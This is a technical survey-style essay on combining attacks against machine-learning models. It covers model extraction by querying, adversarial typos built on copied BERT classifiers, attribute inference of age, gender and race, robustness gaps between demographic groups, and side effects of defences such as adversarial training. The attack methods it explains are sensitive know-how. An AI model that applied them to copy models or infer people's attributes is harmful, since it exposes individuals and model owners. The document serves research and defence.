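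That is only partly convincing, because at each age that smoothing adds to someone's interval, the smoothed model predicts "high risk" and the original model predicts the opposite. If the original model is as reliable at those ages as it was on the test set, the added years are all mistakes. Using more copies makes the smoothed model more consistent but doesn't remove this conflict.

Moving the boundary also reveals more about the ages of people on the other side of it. If it moves from 36.5 to 30, a high-risk label becomes compatible with more ages, but the opposite label with fewer. Jin and colleagues measured only high-risk labels, and only for people who received one from both models. This leaves out anyone who lost that label because the boundary moved past their age in the other direction. The selection favours longer intervals, though it is hard to say by how much.

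At the weakest noise level, the median certified radius was 4.97 years, which guarantees an interval of 9.94 years. Smoothing didn't lengthen the median interval, which is unsurprising because that interval was already more than twice the guaranteed length without it. The radius may depend more on the number of noisy copies than on the model. When all 5,000 copies agree, the largest radius the formula can give at this noise level is 0.311, which equals 4.97 years if one unit is about 16 years. The median radius with 1,000 copies, 4.15 years, implies the same conversion. Sixteen years is probably the standard deviation of age in the data, since the researchers standardised the model's inputs.

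Smoothing worked better against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs typical training images. Jin and colleagues tested a label-only version, which makes small changes to an image and checks whether the label changes, as a decision-based evasion attack does. On a face classifier, smoothing lowered the attack's success rate from 73 to 21 percent while the classifier remained 98.4 percent accurate. More noise lowered the success rate to 4 percent. Training the classifier with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the model, lowered the success rate to 17 percent, but only with accuracy down to 61.7 percent. Smoothing did much less to stop attackers from copying a model, except by making the model itself less accurate.

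### How much depends on the assumptions?

The fixed endpoint at 60 makes the improvement in the age search look larger. Jin and colleagues say that raising the age further wouldn't flip a high-risk prediction in this setting, so older ages are also compatible with the label. If the search range ended at 100, the median intervals would be 63.50 and 69.96 years, and smoothing would lengthen the interval by 10 percent instead of 27 percent. The measured interval also excludes the true age of anyone over 60.

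The attacker's knowledge of every other attribute matters more. In a linear classifier with weight w₁ on the sensitive attribute and w₂ on another, an error of e in the other attribute shifts the apparent boundary along the sensitive one by |w₂/w₁| · e. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4, an error of 1 shifts it by about 1.33, and the shift grows as w₁ shrinks.

Wu and colleagues show that such errors can ruin an otherwise perfect attack. Their extreme case is a model whose output depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, so changing any one answer flips the prediction. An attacker who knows all the other answers is always right. If the attacker knows ten other answers, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the success rate falls to 67 percent, and with twenty it falls to 56 percent.

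An attacker who knows the other attributes may be able to impute the missing one without the model. The insurance records include blood pressure, number of medications and number of chronic conditions, all of which probably help to predict age. Jin and colleagues compare the smoothed model with the original, but don't compare either with imputation.

The base model's perfect accuracy is unusual and suggests that the high-risk flag follows a fairly simple rule. A less accurate model wouldn't in itself make the search fail, because the victim's true age is always compatible with the label the model gave them. But Jin and colleagues also allow for an attacker who doesn't see that label and infers it from what happened next, such as an offer of a service. If a person overruled the model, this attacker would search on the wrong side of the boundary.

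A guaranteed interval is most useful for a numerical attribute such as age. For a yes-or-no attribute, it protects the person only if R is larger than the distance between the two values. At the strongest noise level, the median radius was 14.06 years, or about 0.9 standard deviations if the conversion above is right. The two values of an evenly split yes-or-no attribute are two standard deviations apart, so a radius of that size wouldn't guarantee any uncertainty about it. In a photograph, ethnicity isn't a separate input, so an attacker can't change it while holding the other inputs fixed.

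## Copying the model to prepare both attacks

Most of the stronger attacks of both kinds need gradients or embeddings from inside a model. An attacker with black-box access can approximate both by training a copy on the target's answers. Some of the adversarial examples built on the copy will transfer, meaning they also fool the target. The attacker can also run a person's text or photograph through the copy and infer an attribute from the resulting embedding.

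### Training the copy

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The attacker sends seed inputs to the target model and trains a first copy on the outputs. The attacker then uses the copy to design new inputs, sends them to the target, and retrains the copy, repeating these steps until the query budget runs out.

One early method creates the new inputs the same way an evasion attacker would. It applies one fast gradient sign step to every input the target has already labelled, changing each pixel by a tenth of its range. Each round doubles the dataset, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds. The gradient comes from the copy, so each new input requires only one query to the target.

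Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measure a copy by its accuracy (how often it is right) and its fidelity (how often it gives the same label as the target). The two can differ a lot. If the target and the copy are each right on 90 of 100 inputs but are wrong on different ones, they agree on only 80.

Neither measure is a good indicator of transfer, meaning how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the target. Juuti and colleagues found that predicted labels are enough to train an accurate copy, but that class probabilities and a matching architecture improve transfer. Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies reproduce the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. An adversarial example has to cause a mistake, so a copy that agrees with the target on ordinary photographs may still be a poor guide to which inputs will fool the target.

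### What are evasion attempts worth to someone making a copy?

Duddu and colleagues point out that evasion attackers usually discard the queries that didn't produce an adversarial example, although these would be valuable to anyone training a copy of the model.

A linear classifier shows why inputs near the decision boundary are so informative. An input exactly on the boundary satisfies the equation w·x + b = 0, whereas an ordinary label gives only an inequality, which narrows down where the boundary could be. With two attributes, the boundary is a line, and the points (2, 1) and (−2, 4) determine it as 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. A deep network's boundary bends, so the attacker needs boundary points in many places.

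Failed attempts at adversarial examples are also useful for training the copy. According to *DualCF* (2022), a copy trained on queries far from the target's boundary and their counterfactual explanations, which lie just across it, tends to place its own boundary halfway between the two. Those explanations come from the service, but successful adversarial examples should cause the same problem. Suppose the original input is at 0, the target's boundary is at 10 and the adversarial example is at 10.1. The copy may place its boundary near 5. Adding a failed attempt at 9.9, which the target still labelled correctly, would move the copy's boundary close to 10.

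With a label-only search that takes 2,500 queries per record, a budget of 45,000 queries, the largest that Oliynyk and colleagues allowed, would cover the surroundings of only 18 photographs. The same budget could instead be used to label 45,000 different photographs, which is probably a better way to learn a whole classifier. The search queries are worth using to copy the model only if somebody has already made them.

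Measurements of the gain from querying near the boundary are hard to find. *SAME* (2023) repeats an earlier claim that inputs near the boundary can greatly reduce the number of queries, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists adversarial examples as one way to generate informative queries. The new attacks by Juuti and colleagues improved transfer by 29 to 44 percentage points and accuracy by up to 46 points over earlier attacks. But the improvement doesn't measure what boundary queries contribute, because the earlier attacks already used them and the new ones also tuned the copy's training settings.

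Oliynyk and colleagues set up a better comparison, running 180 configurations against each of three target models. The configurations combined three architectures for the copy, three sources of data, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries, including random choice and adversarial examples. The main findings they list concern the target's accuracy, the attacker's data and the use of pre-trained networks, but not a benefit from adversarial queries. This suggests that any such benefit was not the most important factor.

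All of these studies use the copy to generate their adversarial queries. No published experiment seems to have compared the queries left over from an evasion attack on the target with an equal number of ordinary queries.

### Adversarial typos from a copied BERT

The most detailed evidence on what a copy can do comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers fine-tune BERT, or train it further, to adapt it to a task. An attacker can start from the same public model, so the copy already has much in common with the target before the attacker sends a query.

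In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied sentiment and topic classifiers. Their attacker didn't have the target's training data, so it queried the target with Amazon reviews or news articles instead. At Google's prices at the time, sending as many queries as there were records in the target's training set cost $7.10 in total for a classifier of blog posts and $520 for one of Yelp reviews.

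The attacker used the copy's gradients to find the most influential words in a text, then added typing errors such as swapped letters to those words. The table gives percentages for copies trained with one query per training record. Transfer is the share of altered texts that the target misclassified.

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer, using the copy's gradients | Transfer, best attack without gradients |
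|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.5 | 85.3 | 48.6 | 27.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 94.1 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| AG news articles | 94.5 | 90.5 | 47.5 | 25.6 |
| Blog posts | 97.1 | 88.2 | 64.9 | 52.9 |

Gradients clearly help, but the attacks without gradients seem to have used the copy too, because their success changed when the copy was trained on more queries. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of seeing inside the copy, not the benefit of having a copy instead of attacking the target directly. The target may also have misclassified some of the altered texts even without the changes, since it misclassified 14.5 percent of unaltered Trustpilot reviews.

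In these results, a copy's accuracy was a poor guide to how often its adversarial examples transferred. On AG news, a large BERT copied from another large BERT had an accuracy of 91.0 percent and a transfer rate of 59.3 percent. A large BERT copied from a smaller one was almost as accurate, at 90.7 percent, but its transfer rate was only 37.2 percent. When the Yelp classifier returned labels without probabilities, the copy's accuracy fell only from 94.1 to 93.7 percent, but its transfer rate fell from 35.5 to 21.6 percent.

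### Attributes from a copied BERT

In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of copy for attribute inference. The sensitive attributes were the age group and gender of people who wrote Trustpilot reviews and blog posts and, for AG news, which of five well-known people an article mentioned.

The attacker already has the victim's text and follows Song and Shmatikov's procedure, but uses the copy's embeddings because the target model's are hidden.

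The researchers varied the number of queries from a tenth to five times the size of the target's training set. The next table shows the results from a revised version of the study, *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The attribute columns give the average accuracy for age and gender, and all figures are percentages.

| Queries used to train the copy | Blog: copy's accuracy | Blog: attributes | Trustpilot: copy's accuracy | Trustpilot: attributes |
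|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, guessing the commonest value | – | 50.4 | – | 61.9 |
| None, BERT without fine-tuning | – | 56.0 | – | 50.6 |
| News, 0.1× | 18.0 | 64.4 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| News, 1× | 83.1 | 66.1 | 84.2 | 63.1 |
| News, 5× | 87.6 | 64.6 | 85.5 | 62.3 |
| Amazon reviews, 0.1× | 36.8 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Amazon reviews, 1× | 88.2 | 65.7 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Amazon reviews, 5× | 92.8 | 65.6 | 85.8 | 63.2 |
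| Same source as the target's data, 1× | 95.6 | 65.6 | 86.5 | 63.8 |

On blog posts, the attack beat both baselines by a useful margin. On Trustpilot, it was at best three percentage points better than always guessing the most common value. When the target was XLNet and the copy was a different language model, BERT, the attack scored 61.9 percent on Trustpilot, no better than that guess. The researchers call the leak severe despite the Trustpilot results.

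They also describe the attack on AG news as 3.57 to 4.97 times as effective as the baselines, but this is a ratio of failure rates. The attack's F1 score was 86, compared with 50 for guessing the most common value and 31 for BERT without fine-tuning, so by the usual ratio of scores it was 1.7 to 2.8 times as good. The revised paper doesn't describe removing the five people's names from the articles, so an attacker may have been able to read them there.

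### A bad copy leaks as much as a good one

In the table's first row with news queries, the copy of the blog classifier got only 18 percent of the posts right across ten topics, so it had barely learned the target's task. Yet an attacker could infer age and gender from its embeddings almost as well as from those of a copy with 95.6 percent accuracy. On Trustpilot, attribute inference became slightly worse as the number of queries grew and the copy improved.

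He and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the target return distorted probabilities. On AG News, the distortion cut the copy's accuracy from 72 to 48 percent, but the F1 score for attribute inference fell only from 84 to 82.

They conclude that the target's predictions pass sensitive information to the copy. If that were the main cause, a copy that learned little from the target should reveal less. A simpler explanation is that the information is already in the text, and almost any fine-tuning helps a small classifier extract it from BERT's embeddings. The baseline without fine-tuning was also suspiciously weak. On Trustpilot, it scored 11 points lower than always guessing the most common value would, and a well-trained classifier should at least match that.

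Two further comparisons would settle whether the target contributes anything. The researchers could fine-tune BERT on the same queries with labels from an unrelated model. They could also fine-tune BERT directly on the auxiliary texts to predict age and gender, which an attacker who holds the victim's text can do without querying the target.

The study also doesn't show a special risk to people in the training data, because Chen and colleagues tested the attack only on the target's training texts. When they used those texts as queries, the copy revealed blog writers' attributes no better than a copy trained on other posts from the same source (63.6 against 64.0 percent).

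This weakens the case that evasion helps attribute inference. Evasion queries would help only if they improved the copy and the better copy revealed more. The first condition is plausible but poorly measured, and the second didn't hold in the BERT experiments.

### Has anyone run both attacks from one copy?

The two BERT projects share several researchers, three datasets and much of their method. Their copies of the blog classifier have the same accuracy to the nearest tenth of a point. Running both attacks on one copy would have been easy, but neither project reports doing so. The attribute inference papers cite the transfer of adversarial examples as earlier work.

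Based on the combined published figures, an attacker who spent about $7 on the blog classifier could have expected 65 percent of adversarial texts to transfer and guessed age and gender with about 66 percent accuracy. Using one set of queries for both attacks would have saved money, but neither attack would have made the other more effective.

Extraction has changed since these experiments, which are more than four years old. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces it from attacks on simple models in 2016 to attacks that use many accounts to collect a large language model's answers and then train another model on them. In 2024, researchers recovered part of the weights of production language models using only queries.

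Extracting image models now takes fewer queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) first trains the copy on synthetic images from an image generator. It then sends some of those images to the target once each and trains the copy further on the returned labels. The method works for both extraction and the transfer of adversarial examples. Oliynyk and colleagues also used generated images, and needed about a hundredth of the queries to match earlier attacks that had no access to real data. If an attacker can make a good copy from a modest number of ordinary-looking images, the data left over from an evasion attack is less useful.

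No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the BERT attribute experiment on a copy of a recent large language model. There is also less reason to do so now, because an attacker who has someone's blog posts can ask a capable language model to guess the writer's age and gender.

### Copies as shadow models

A copy can also serve as a shadow model. Duddu and colleagues tested this for property inference, the middle step in Liu and colleagues' chain. The attacker had to decide which of two proportions the target's training data had, such as 45 or 55 percent men. The attacker trained the shadow models independently in one version, and on the target's predictions for ordinary face photographs in the others. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, averaged over five runs, for sex in CelebA and race in UTKFace.

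| Shadow models | CelebA, 45 or 55% | CelebA, 47.5 or 52.5% | UTKFace, 45 or 55% | UTKFace, 47.5 or 52.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 70.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 45.5 |
| Copied, different architecture | 98.0 | 96.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 |
| Copied, same architecture | 99.0 | 98.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 |

These gains are far larger than the average of 7.7 points that Liu and colleagues got by adding perturbation sizes. The independent baseline for CelebA was unstable, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points at the easier setting, but that can't account for an increase from 70 to 98 percent.

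It is less clear how the attack worked. Property inference needs shadow models whose proportions the attacker knows, but every copy learns from the same target, whose proportion the attacker is trying to infer. Duddu and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the copies. They may have varied the proportions in the photographs they used as queries, but it isn't obvious why that would work so well.

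The experiment supports the idea that a shadow model closer to the target is better for practicing the attack. It doesn't test whether adversarial examples bring a shadow model closer, because the attacker used none. The attacker also inferred only a statistic of the training data, not anyone's attributes.

Their experiment with reconstructed training photographs, described earlier, tests a different part of the route, the effect of better auxiliary data on attribute inference. The gains grew steadily with the share of auxiliary data that the attacker replaced:

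| Share replaced | CelebA, sex (AUC) | UTKFace, race (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.629 |
| 25% | 0.715 | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.731 | 0.660 |
| 75% | 0.740 | 0.674 |

The attacker held 1,500 auxiliary photographs and reconstructed 500 of the target's 1,000 training photographs. Replacing three quarters of the auxiliary photographs would take 1,125 reconstructions, so either the attacker reused some reconstructions or the percentages refer to a smaller set.

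Adversarial examples do not bring the same gain, because they add no new people to the auxiliary data. An attacker also does not need a copy of the model if they can see the gradients needed for reconstruction, for example in federated learning, where several parties train a model together.

### Should extraction count as a combination?

Liu and colleagues accept that extraction would strengthen many attacks, but they exclude it because it turns a black-box model into a white-box one. They focus on cases where one attack adds information to another without changing the main method.

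This view has some merit. A copy of the model helps with nearly every attack, so counting it as a link would make almost any two attacks look connected. In the BERT studies, evasion and attribute inference both benefit from the copy but not from each other, so calling them a combination would be misleading.

But the stated reason is too strong, because a copy gives white-box access only to an imitation of the target. Between 35 and 65 percent of the adversarial texts built on the BERT copies fooled the target, and a true white-box attacker could have checked every one of them against the target's gradients. The exclusion also fits poorly with the stages Liu and colleagues define. Their preparation stage includes training a surrogate model to simulate the target, and they give copying the target as an example of the execution stage.

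The choice also has a practical drawback, because an attacker who can only query the model can't run the attribute inference attack or the full chain that ends with it. Extraction is the obvious substitute, and it could have been tested by replacing the target's embeddings with a copy's and measuring how much accuracy was lost.

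## Using inferred attributes to choose and build adversarial examples

An attacker who has inferred people's sex, age or ethnicity could use these guesses for evasion in two ways. Combining guesses from many records gives an estimate of the make-up of the training data, which might help the attacker build a better substitute model. A guess about one person suggests which group that person belongs to, and a model can be easier to fool on one group's inputs than on another's.

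### Matching the training data

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples would transfer better if they were built on a substitute model that matches the target's inferred attributes, but no known study has tested this. Existing evidence covers only some of the steps from inferring attributes to building the examples.

There is reasonable evidence that knowing the training data helps adversarial examples transfer. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) compared recent attacks on image classifiers by what each attacker knew. They concluded that attackers without access to the model could do almost as well as those with access if they knew more about the training data or the training process. But knowing more about the data usually means having the training data itself or fresh samples from the same distribution. An attacker who learns that 20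 percent of the training faces were women can match that proportion in the auxiliary photographs, but the photographs will otherwise differ from the training data as much as before.

There is very little evidence on whether matching one attribute's share makes the substitute any better. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) sets out eight cases in which attacker and victim agree or differ on the source of their data, the model architecture and the balance of classes. One case changes only the class balance, which is close to a test of the conjecture, but class balance is different from the balance of a sensitive attribute within the classes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to detectors of faked images but keeps the classes balanced throughout, so it leaves this case out.

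A linear classifier suggests that the effect could be small. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 10, cutting one class's share of the training data from 50 to 20 percent shifts the score by about 1.39 but doesn't change the weights, so the best direction for the perturbation stays the same. The distance to the decision boundary rises from 2 to at most 11.39/5 = 2.28, so an attacker who makes the perturbation 14 percent longer than the substitute requires will succeed without knowing the share.

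A sensitive attribute should matter even less than the class. If a photograph shows whether someone is a woman, and each sex's smiles look the same in the training data as elsewhere, the ideal smile detector doesn't depend on the share of women in that data. Real networks do depend on it, because they have fewer examples of a rare group to learn from, but nobody seems to have measured how much this changes which adversarial examples transfer.

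Attackers also have more direct ways to improve transfer, which don't require inferring anyone's attributes. *BlackboxBench* (2023) finds that similar architectures don't reliably predict transfer, and proposes comparing the perturbations that fool each model. An attacker who can query the target could then adjust the substitute until its perturbations resemble the target's. For intrusion detection, *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) also reports that mismatched data weaken transfer, but recommends varying the attacker's data so that the examples work across many distributions.

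### Some groups are closer to the boundary

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) asked whether neural networks are easier to fool on some groups' inputs than on others', a difference they call robustness bias. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs can have this bias. In their illustration, a perturbation of a given size can fool such a classifier on 70 percent of one group's inputs and 30 percent of another's.

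For each group, they plotted the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than a distance τ from the decision boundary. They then compared the area under this curve with the area for everyone else.

The distances to the decision boundary could be calculated exactly only for logistic regression. For deep networks, they were estimated with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, two white-box attacks that look for small perturbations. Each successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary can't be farther away than an adversarial example on its other side. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, but for the smoothed model, not the original.

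The estimates show which group is closer to the boundary more reliably than they show how much closer it is. Across 151 groups, including ordinary object classes such as cats, the direction of the difference found by the attacks matched the exact calculation in 125 cases (83 percent). Smoothing matched it in 101 (67 percent), and random guessing would match it in about half.

The demographic comparisons used networks that predicted a person's age group from face photographs in UTKFace and a second dataset, Adience. On UTKFace, Black faces were less robust than the others in every network, and Asian faces were more robust. Adience has labels for gender but not race, and robustness on it hardly differed by gender.

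Some of the measured differences may come from ordinary accuracy. The curve counts only correctly classified inputs but divides by the size of the whole group, so the area under it equals

accuracy × average distance of the correctly classified inputs

If a model is right for 75 percent of one group and 60 percent of another, the second group's area is 20 percent smaller even when the average distances are equal. The networks in this study were right on only 66 to 71 percent of UTKFace images, so their accuracy could easily differ between groups. This matters less to an attacker who only wants wrong answers, because a photograph the model already misclassifies needs no perturbation.

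An attacker would also have to know which group is easier to fool on a particular target. Nanda and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker might be able to learn this without querying the target. Most of their networks started from public models trained on ImageNet, and differences between groups often appeared after a single pass through the face data. In more than 80 percent of comparisons, the group that was easier to fool at that point was also easier to fool at the end of training. An attacker could therefore train a similar network and test which group is easier to fool on it. But the results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 varied between networks, so this wouldn't always work.

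### Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal robustness

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, also compared ethnic groups on UTKFace. They used the gap between the model's two highest class scores to estimate distance to the decision boundary, which takes one query but is imprecise. Training the network to have similar error rates across groups reduced the average gap and made the network easier to fool, with perturbations causing up to 9 percent more errors. In the ethnicity experiments, the network predicted ethnicity itself, so an attacker could have read the attribute from its answer.

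Their theoretical model shows why error rates are a poor guide to robustness. Each input is a single number. One group's inputs follow a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other's follow a curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of K. The boundary that gives both groups the same error rate is at

−1 + 2 / (K + 1)

With K = 2, the boundary is at −0.33 and the model is wrong for 25 percent of each group. If an attacker can move every input by up to 0.3, the error rate rises to 36 percent in the narrow group but only to 30 percent in the wide one, because more of the narrow group's inputs lie just inside the boundary. Someone who checked only the original error rates would see no difference between the groups.

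### The easier group depends on the task

More recent experiments don't support a general rule about whose photographs are easiest to attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports attacks that make models mistake one celebrity for another. Men were easier to impersonate than women. Attacks between two White or two South Asian celebrities succeeded 62 percent of the time, while no pairing that involved a Black celebrity exceeded 29 percent. The experiments used only ten celebrities, two or three in each of these racial groups, so the differences could easily come from the particular people chosen.

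*FairDeFace* (2025) compares methods that alter a photograph to stop software from recognising the person. Most methods worked least well for Black men. One of them, Fawkes, uses adversarial perturbations. Its success fell by tens of percentage points when the recognition model differed from the one it was designed to fool.

Black people's faces were harder to attack in both of these comparisons, whereas Nanda and colleagues found them easier to attack. The tasks differ, because pushing a face into the wrong age group requires crossing any nearby boundary, while impersonation requires reaching a particular person's region and hiding requires leaving one's own. An attacker who applied a group ranking from one task to another could end up choosing the harder targets.

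### One perturbation that separates two groups

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) searched for a perturbation that affects groups differently. They attacked a publicly available classifier that labels images as explicit or normal. With black-box access, they evolved a mask that changes the brightness, colour or shape of different parts of a photograph. They kept the masks that made the classifier label one group's faces explicit and the other's normal, and bred new masks from them.

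For Black and White faces, the best of three masks made the classifier label 84 percent of one group as explicit and 12 percent of the other. An attacker could therefore guess a person's group from the classifier's answer with 86 percent accuracy. The other two masks gave accuracies of 73 and 84 percent. Masks for guessing gender, or whether someone was over 25, gave 64 to 66 percent.

Cerreta and Costa's attack is the closest anyone has come to a direct link from adversarial examples to attribute inference, though its masks don't have to be small. It appeared after the survey by Duddu and colleagues. Its practical gain is doubtful, because the search took around ten million queries and the attacker already had the photographs and 7,000 labelled faces, enough to train a classifier directly. Cerreta and Costa present the attack partly as a way to use somebody else's system and leave its owner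 with the blame.

In the opposite direction, the result shows that a person's group can largely determine whether a given perturbation works. An attacker who knew the group could choose a mask to suit it and send the altered photograph only once. But Cerreta and Costa didn't test this use, and an attacker with a perturbation that worked on everyone wouldn't need to know the group.

### What is it worth to know the group?

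Suppose evasion succeeds on 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and the groups are equal in size. An attacker who chooses targets at random succeeds half the time, but one who knows everyone's group can raise that to 60 percent by attacking only members of A.

Now suppose the attacker infers the group and is right for 70 percent of each. Of the people labelled A, 70 percent belong to A and 30 percent to B, so the success rate is

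0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 54%

When groups A and B are the same size, the gain over random choice is (r − ½)(a − b), where r is the accuracy of attribute inference and a and b are the success rates in A and B. Here, that is 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points. If A, the easier group, made up only 10 percent of the population, random choice would succeed 42 percent of the time. The same inference attack would raise this by only about 2 points, because most of the people it labelled A would belong to B.

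Attribute inference also adds work. To fool the model on 100 people, the attacker needs 200 attempts when choosing targets at random, or about 185 when choosing them by inferred group. But finding 185 people labelled A means running attribute inference on about 370. Inference therefore reduces the attacker's total work only if one evasion attempt takes more than 25 times as much work as one inference. A label-only search that takes thousands of queries per input would meet that condition, but sending a ready-made perturbation once would not.

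Using inferred groups brings a small overall gain but substantially changes how the attacks are distributed. The attacker who uses them aims 70 percent of the attacks at A, whereas random choice spreads the attacks evenly across the groups.

### Measuring each input instead

An attacker who can query the model does better to estimate how close each input is to the decision boundary, because a group average is a poor guide to any particular person. In the example, the attack fails on 40 percent of group A's inputs and succeeds on 40 percent of group B's.

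Suppose the attacker has a test that correctly identifies 70 percent of the vulnerable inputs and 70 percent of the resistant ones in each group. The test might use the gap between the two highest class scores. Since half of all inputs are vulnerable, 70 percent of the inputs that the test labels vulnerable will actually be vulnerable. The table compares this with what the attacker gains from knowing each person's group, assuming there are plenty of people to choose from.

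| What the attacker knows | Evasion succeeds on |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the targets | 50% |
| Group, inferred with 70% accuracy | 54% |
| Group, known for certain | 60% |
| Result of the 70% accurate vulnerability test | 70% |
| Test result and inferred group | 73% |
| Test result and true group | 78% |
| Exact distance of every input to the boundary | 100% |

A vulnerability test helps the attacker much more than an equally accurate guess about the group. Group information still adds a few points when the test is imperfect, but it adds nothing when the attacker has exact distances, because the attacker then already knows which inputs the attack will work on.

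The case for attribute inference is weaker still when the ethnicity guess and the gap between the model's scores come from the same query. An attacker who infers ethnicity from the scores already has the gap, and the guess can't contain more information about the input's vulnerability than the scores do. An attacker with labelled auxiliary records would do better to learn from them which scores go with successful attacks. With white-box access, the attacker can run the whole evasion attack privately and see whether it works.

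### When the attribute could still help

Inferred attributes are most likely to be useful when the attacker can't test inputs on the target beforehand. Duddu and colleagues give the example of malware that has to get past a classifier on a victim's machine on the first attempt. A failed attempt may expose the attacker, so even a small improvement in the chance of success could be worth some preparation.

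The attacker must also be free to choose among many people. Someone who needs to fool the model on one particular photograph can't switch to a person from an easier group. They could at most use the inferred attribute to help choose which perturbation to use or how large to make it.

Even then, the attacker has to get the attribute without making the query they are trying to avoid. They might get it from an earlier attack on a different model that had processed the same people's data, or from scores they saw before losing access. If it comes from a public profile, the attacker is using imputation, not attribute inference against a model.

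All of the group comparisons above used faces, but photographs are a poor setting for combining attribute inference with adversarial examples because they often show the attribute. Medical or financial records are more likely to hide it. There, an attacker would first have to show that the model is easier to fool for one group, then infer who belongs to that group. No known study has measured how inferring an attribute affects the success of an evasion attack, for records or for photographs.

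## How defences against one attack affect the other

Developers usually defend a model against one attack at a time, but each defence can change how well other attacks work. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) conjecture that these side effects arise because defences change how much a model overfits or memorises its training data. If an attacker combines evasion with attribute inference, a defence may make one of these attacks harder and the other easier.

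### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. At each step, the developer uses a method such as PGD to find a perturbation that raises the loss on each training record, then updates the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed records. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, but less reliably away from new ones. Suppose PGD fails to change the label of 80 percent of training images and 50 percent of new images. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever PGD fails, and "non-member" otherwise, will be right about 80 percent of the training images and 50 percent of the new ones, or 65 percent overall if there are equally many of each. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial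 Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) found that membership inference worked better on adversarially trained models, and that training with a larger ε made it more accurate. A defence against evasion can therefore make perturbation sizes more informative about membership.

Adversarial training can also help an attacker reconstruct training data. An attacker who adjusts an image to raise an ordinary model's score for some class usually gets an adversarial example with no recognisable content. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) showed on CIFAR10 that reconstruction by this method becomes feasible against an adversarially trained model.

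The effect on attribute inference is less clear. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring how defences affect other risks. They used it to infer race and sex from the outputs of models trained on census records (CENSUS) and face photographs (LFW). The table gives the attack's balanced accuracy in percent, with standard errors.

| ε in training | CENSUS, race | CENSUS, sex | LFW, race | LFW, sex |
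|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.58 ± 0.88 | 65.06 ± 1.21 | 66.80 ± 4.07 | 76.59 ± 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 59.64 ± 0.53 | 65.88 ± 0.80 | 68.41 ± 6.43 | 76.16 ± 0.74 |
| 0.03 | 60.23 ± 0.63 | 66.23 ± 0.58 | 68.64 ± 3.65 | 75.22 ± 0.91 |
| 0.06 | 60.28 ± 0.31 | 66.78 ± 1.09 | 72.37 ± 2.79 | 75.06 ± 1.30 |
| 0.10 | 60.60 ± 0.59 | 67.44 ± 1.07 | 67.79 ± 5.38 | 75.78 ± 1.42 |

Waheed and colleagues treat changes of less than five points as insignificant, and the attack's success on each CENSUS attribute changed by no more than two and a half. It did rise at every step for both attributes, though, and if adversarial training made no difference, five independent results would come out in increasing order only once in 120 times. But the CENSUS models' ordinary test accuracy also rose at every step, from 81.99 to 83.70 percent, so the attack may have benefited from the models' greater accuracy rather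 than their robustness.

On LFW, the largest change in inference accuracy for race was 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.9, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. The defence also worked poorly on LFW. The defended model classified only 33 percent of adversarial examples correctly at ε = 0.06, where race inference peaked. Waheed and colleagues conclude that they can't say whether adversarial training affects attribute inference.

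### When the attribute helps with the task

Adversarial training had a clearer effect on face recognition models, in which each class is a person. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an attack that infers people's gender, hair colour and racial appearance without their photographs. A photograph has no separate field for gender, so the attacker uses an image generator to edit strangers' photographs so that the versions differ, as far as possible, only in apparent gender. The attacker then checks which versions get higher scores for the victim's class and adds up the differences over many photographs.

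Attribute inference identified gender correctly 93.08 percent of the time on ordinary models and 96.62 percent on adversarially trained ones, which halves the error rate. The adversarially trained models leaked more even though they were about five percentage points less accurate at recognising people. They also leaked more with uncropped photographs, where their recognition accuracy was 55.23 percent, compared with 78.75 percent for the ordinary models.

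Struppek and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely partly on subtle patterns that a small perturbation can destroy. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that survive such perturbations, such as hair and eyes, which also reveal the attributes that people notice. The researchers measured which pixels influenced each network and found that the adversarially trained one depended more on eyes and hair.

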